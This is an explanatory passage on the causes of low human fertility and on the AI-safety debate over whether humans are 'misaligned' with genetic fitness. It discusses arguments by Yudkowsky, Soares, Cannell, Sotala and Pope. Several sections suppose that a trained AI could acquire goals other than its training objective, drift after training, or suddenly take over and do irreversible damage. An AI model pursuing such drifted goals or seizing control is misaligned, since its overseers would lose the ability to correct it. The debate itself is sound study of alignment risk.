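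But relatives don't all have the same effect on fertility. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that women tend to have more children when they live near their husband's parents and fewer when they live near their own. The prestige account has a different gap, because most of its models assume that high-status people have smaller families. These models can explain how the behavior spreads but not why those people adopted it. Boyd and Richerson's answer is that competition for top positions leaves less time for children, but this is close to the status account.

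Large families in some religious communities suggest that culture affects fertility, but other differences could help explain them. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, often have large families within a low-fertility country, and they keep their own norms while adopting some of its technology. They also limit schooling and outside careers, so they give up less to raise a large family than their neighbors would. A better test of cultural influence would compare people with the same education and income who live among different neighbors.

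### Testing economic and cultural explanations together

Colleran argues that rival theories of low fertility often predict the same individual behavior. A woman who stops at two children after seeing that her prosperous neighbors have two may be imitating them because they are admired, or she may have learned from them what it costs to educate a child and how well it pays. Colleran also argues that researchers should ask separately how low fertility originates, how it spreads and what maintains it. For example, rising returns to schooling could start the decline among educated families, and it could then spread by imitation to families who gain much less from schooling.

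In 2013, Mary Shenk and colleagues compared the theories in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh where fertility had fallen quickly. They fitted separate statistical models based on the risk of death, on the economic costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children, and on the spread of small-family norms. The economic models best explained both the number of births and the number of surviving children, although the results suggested that several causes acted together.

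In any such comparison, it is hard to decide what education measures. Colleran points out that researchers usually treat it as an economic variable, but school also exposes people to new ideas and new acquaintances. A model that treats the whole effect of education as economic will therefore count some cultural influence as support for the economic theory.

In a 2014 study of 22 communities in rural Poland, Colleran and colleagues addressed part of this problem by separating a woman's own education from the average education in her community. The community average had the larger effect on fertility, and less educated women had fewer children than expected when they lived among educated neighbors. Returns to the women's own schooling can't easily explain this, but we would expect it if they were adopting their neighbors' norms. The evidence isn't decisive, because educated communities may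 also have better jobs, more expensive ways of raising children, or stiffer competition for parents.

The evidence for imitation is weaker where the decline has only just begun. Colleran reports that studies of social networks and contraception have had equivocal results, and that even a clear absence of clustering would be hard to interpret. If the few women who use contraception aren't connected to one another, social learning may be unimportant, or nearly everyone may be conforming to the traditional norm. The Polish communities were further along in the decline, so people there had more small families to imitate.

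Economic calculation also seems not to fully explain fertility in countries where it has been low for decades. In *Economic resources and parity among US women*, Behrman, Marshall and Percheski asked young American women to choose between imaginary families that differed in money and in number of children. They expected the women to favor more children when they had more money, but concluded that a rational-actor framework is "insufficient for understanding contemporary US fertility declines." Like Lim's experiments, this one measured preferences instead of births. The result counts against the simplest version of the economic theory, in which people have as many children as they can afford to raise well. It doesn't distinguish between the status and cultural explanations, because a woman who wants two children whatever her income could be trying to keep up with other parents or following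 a norm.

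## Judging the claim that humans are misaligned with genetic fitness

Some writers on AI safety treat human evolution as a warning about AI. Natural selection favored genes that raised fitness throughout human history, yet people came to want other things, and use contraception to have sex without having children. Training an AI to do well on some objective might likewise give it a different goal. In this debate, a system is *misaligned* when its goals differ from what it was selected or trained for.

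Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's edition of the list, uses the human example to support several points. One is that humans "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness," so training an AI hard on an exact measure of success need not make that measure its goal. Yudkowsky also worries about the timing, because he thinks the link between human behavior and fitness broke long after farming began, when contraception and other technology arrived too fast for selection to respond and culture began to shape people more. He also argues that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but does not correct a goal that happens to fit the training cases, so an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behavior does not.

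Nate Soares, also of MIRI, writing as So8res (2022), separated two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He thought it should be uncontroversial that people don't literally optimize for fitness and often trade it away for other things. He considered a second claim more open to dispute, that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares presented their wider case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Huntington (2026) describes in a review as using storytelling, analogies and fables.

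The writers who claim that humans are misaligned with genetic fitness use that claim to draw conclusions about machines. The anthropologists who counted descendants in Albuquerque and Uppsala were studying people, so their results bear only on the part of the argument about people.

### Outcomes and motives

The claim that humans are misaligned with genetic fitness can be about outcomes (people leave fewer descendants than they could) or about motives (people don't value fitness as such).

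The Swedish records support the claim about outcomes, since people with larger families left more descendants. But writers on AI often have a much bigger gap in mind. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace (2024) describes the usual accusation that people who cared about spreading their genes would now have fifty-child families. In a comment on Soares's essay, Ben Pace suggested that many women could have 50 to 100 children by having surrogates carry their eggs. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that a woman who tried this would face a severe social backlash, and that her children might face it too.

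The fertility research compares family sizes that Swedes actually had, so it doesn't test extreme cases such as a man having hundreds of children by donating sperm. One man might do that, but all men couldn't at once, because there are not enough women to bear the children. Researchers have therefore found a shortfall of a few children per couple, but a shortfall of dozens is a guess about what a determined individual could achieve.

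Descendant counts are much weaker evidence about motives. Colleran explains that human behavioral ecologists usually ask whether behavior suits its environment and leave open how people arrived at it. A forager who raised six children may have wanted sex, affection, help with finding food and the survival of each child once it was born. She had no concept of a gene and need not have wanted hers to become more common. If a Swede with one child is misaligned because she doesn't value fitness as such, the forager was probably misaligned too. Low fertility made this difference between human motives and fitness easier to see, but didn't create it.

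The offers people would refuse are better evidence about their motives. Soares asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value was gone if their children survived without their genomes, and whether anyone would agree to be killed and replaced by a being that used the same atoms to spread that person's genes. Most people would presumably say no to both. These are thought experiments, but real choices point the same way. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with the AI writer Jacob Cannell, a writer called TekhneMakre notes that men rarely show much interest in donating sperm. Cannell had pointed out earlier that a few men go to extraordinary lengths to do it, sometimes committing serious crimes. Only a few people, then, seem to want as many descendants as possible.

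This half of the claim is older than the debate about AI. In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that minds calculate fitness. They argued that people have many specialized adaptations, which respond to things that were once correlated with fitness, such as food, mates and kin. Writers on AI safety added that a trained machine would end up in a similar position.

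### Eight billion humans

Cannell thinks humans are an example of successful alignment with genetic fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and says humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. (The "sharp left turn" is the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its good behavior doesn't keep up.) Cannell argues that if intelligence regularly made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations that had died out that way. In Cannell's view, it shouldn't matter whether individual humans think about fitness, because the species has done extremely well.

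TekhneMakre replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes in the population, whatever happens to the population's size. A gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbors will spread even if it makes everyone, carriers included, have slightly fewer than before, and even if the species eventually dies out as a result. For example, a bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbors and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, they all shade one another and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

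Fertility researchers use a relative measure too, and a population of eight billion doesn't count as success or failure by that measure. If every family line had grown eightfold, each one's share of the next generation would be unchanged. Population size also doesn't show what people want. TekhneMakre points out that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that population growth may be a temporary side effect of the power it gave them.

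Cannell's argument has some force for AI, because people who build an AI care whether humanity survives and flourishes, which is more like an absolute score than a relative one. By an absolute standard, the mismatch between human motives and fitness has not yet been a disaster for human genes. But Cannell's optimism depends on having many agents whose differences average out. Cannell concedes that the comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over, which would be like one medieval person gaining magical powers. Cannell gives a 50% to 90% chance that the world this person made would still contain plenty of human genes, and accepts that the remaining risk is high.

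### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Sotala imagines breeding moths for a pale color. In one generation, each copy of the pale gene variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, not fitness. In nature, the favored trait can change. English peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the cities and paler again when the air improved.

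On this view, selection gave people many separate desires, including desires for sex, for children and for things that have little to do with either. People still have those desires and weigh them against one another. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them. Limiting the number of children is not new either. Sotala also cites an estimate that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about one-fifth of their children.

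The claim about outcomes holds despite this objection, because behavior can lower fitness whether or not fitness was ever a target. The evidence on infanticide shows that people limited their families long before modern contraception, but not that doing so always had the same effect on fitness. If a mother on the move could carry only one small child, abandoning a newborn might have saved an older sibling, although Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder doubt that trade-offs of this kind explain much about family size before the demographic transition. Swedish parents who stopped at two children had fewer descendants as a result, without any comparable gain.

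The claim about motives also holds up, but it gives less reason to worry about AI. If selection never pushed steadily toward one goal, people's failure to adopt fitness as a goal is less surprising, and an AI trained on a single objective throughout might follow it more faithfully. A commenter replied that selection's criterion stayed constant while the moths changed color. Each color spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction come closer to being the target than any color does. That describes selection fairly, but it doesn't show that selection gave any animal survival and reproduction as a single overriding goal.

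Sotala accepts the weaker warning that training an AI to behave well in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in another. A motive keeps operating when conditions change, even if it no longer has the effect that explains why it exists. Sotala rejects the stronger claim that human history shows an AI's behavior will by default become unrecognizable. The commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* thought the weaker warning was worrying enough, because abstract motives can suddenly produce new behavior. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are ancient, for example, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only once people understood disease. Sotala answered that our ancestors would have understood why we eradicated it.

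Modern fertility fits the weaker version of the misalignment claim better. The Uppsala cohort had 1.7 children on average, which is too few to maximize fitness, but they did not stop reproducing. After the debate with Cannell, TekhneMakre also conceded that evolution doesn't plan and has no goals for people to be misaligned with. The remaining claim is that selection strongly favored one result and produced creatures who try to achieve others.

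### Whether the gap will last

Selection might eventually close the gap. If people who want large families pass that desire on to their children, such people should become more common. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models this as a cultural process in which people acquire lifestyles from their parents and from others.

The simplest case has two lifestyles, one with higher fertility. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of couples have three children, the rest average 1.5, and all children grow up to live as their parents did. The ratio of large-family to small-family couples doubles every generation. After four generations, 64% of couples have large families, and average fertility has risen from 1.65 to 2.46.

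In the model, low fertility can persist if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing and attracting people from large families, because each one undoes some of the recovery before selection can complete it. The model therefore doesn't predict a rebound or rule one out, since the outcome depends on whether culture produces these lifestyles faster than selection removes the people drawn to them.

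Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, expect fertility to recover. They rely on a formula from animal breeding, which the Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition?* describes as the backbone of their paper:

*change per generation = heritability × selection differential*.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited genetic differences. The selection differential is the difference between the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average in the whole population. If people have two children on average, but the average child comes from a family of 2.8, the selection differential for fertility is 0.8. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites an estimate of about 0.15 for the heritability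 of fertility. Multiplying the two numbers shows that average fertility would rise by 0.12 children per generation if nothing else changed.

But other things do change. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that Collins and Page's model implies that fertility should always rise after the demographic transition, whereas it fell in developed countries over the previous half-century. Fertility is also falling in groups where it is still high. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell between those born in the 1950s and those born in the 1980s in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 of the groups into which they divided Indian women.

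They also show that a high-fertility group can shrink if too many of its children leave. Let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in the group and *p* the share who keep its way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1.

If women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay in the group, each generation of the group is 0.96 times the size of the one before. If a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women also join the high-fertility group, but low-fertility women have only 0.33 daughters each, the total population still shrinks, eventually by about 1.3% per generation.

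However, this result is about population size, and fitness is relative. Genes that make people want children can spread in a shrinking population if carriers have more surviving children than other people. Culture can slow that spread only by weakening the link between people's genes and how many children they have.

There is some evidence that it can. For centuries before industrialization, many western Europeans married late or not at all, which kept births down. The economic historians Clark and Cummins, with a coauthor, argue that this pattern lasted more than 500 years because people picked it up from society at large. Parents barely passed on their own fertility choices, so the descendants of unusually large families did not tend to have unusually large families themselves. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in modern France, people from larger families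 still tend to have more children. But after adjustment for social and economic circumstances, this link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of other developed countries had found a stable or growing link, so France may not be typical.

The gap will probably last for at least a few more generations, because genetic change is slow and fertility is still falling even in many groups where it started high. Nobody has good grounds for a confident forecast beyond that.

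The warning about AI doesn't depend on the gap being permanent. In the comments on Soares's essay, Tekofsky argued that evolution is still "training" people, and that birth control favors those who want children for their own sake. Thomas Kwa replied that an AI might not face any further selection of this kind. A mismatch that selection could correct in 50 generations would still matter if a powerful AI could do irreversible damage first.

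### How the cause of low fertility changes the analogy

One possible explanation for small families is that people's motives have stayed much the same but work badly in rich societies. Kaplan's theory is partly of this kind. It holds that parents still respond to the value of skill, but in an economy where doing so no longer maximizes fitness. The parallel for AI is a system that learns behavior in one setting that works badly in a very different one. Developers could try to reduce that risk by training and testing the system in a wider range of situations.

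The simplest version of this story is that people evolved to want sex and then invented contraception. It is popular with writers on AI, but Colleran reports that almost no theoretical work on fertility decline relies on such a mismatch alone. This explanation also does not easily account for western Europe, where people kept births down for centuries without modern contraceptives.

If small families spread mainly because people copy one another, then what people want can change after selection has shaped their brains. A woman from a large family might move to a city and come to want one child because her friends do. The parallel would be an AI that picks up new goals from other AIs, or from what it reads, after its training ends. Testing it on the last day of training would not reveal those goals. Yudkowsky lists both contraception and cultural evolution as parts of the same failure, although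 they call for different precautions. The studies in Bangladesh and Poland, which were not about AI, suggest that economic and cultural causes work together, so AI developers can't tell from the human case which of these dangers to expect.

Every version of the analogy also assumes that training an AI is enough like natural selection for the comparison to hold, which Quintin Pope disputed in a comment on Soares's essay. He argued that selection can change only the genes that build a brain and its reward system, while people form their values over a lifetime of learning. Ancestral humans also had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favor brains that valued it. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, and an AI will probably have a concept of human values during training.

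James Payor replied that training also selects for an AI's results regardless of how it gets them. Training keeps whatever small adjustments improve performance, and has no separate store of values to correct. Payor added that our ancestors did have ideas close to fitness, such as the power of one's family or a multitude of descendants. Pope answered that this helps explain why people are more likely to care about their families than about donating as much sperm as possible. Birth rates can't settle this disagreement. People would have small families today whether their ancestors failed to value fitness because they lacked the concept, or because selection rarely produces minds that want what it favors.
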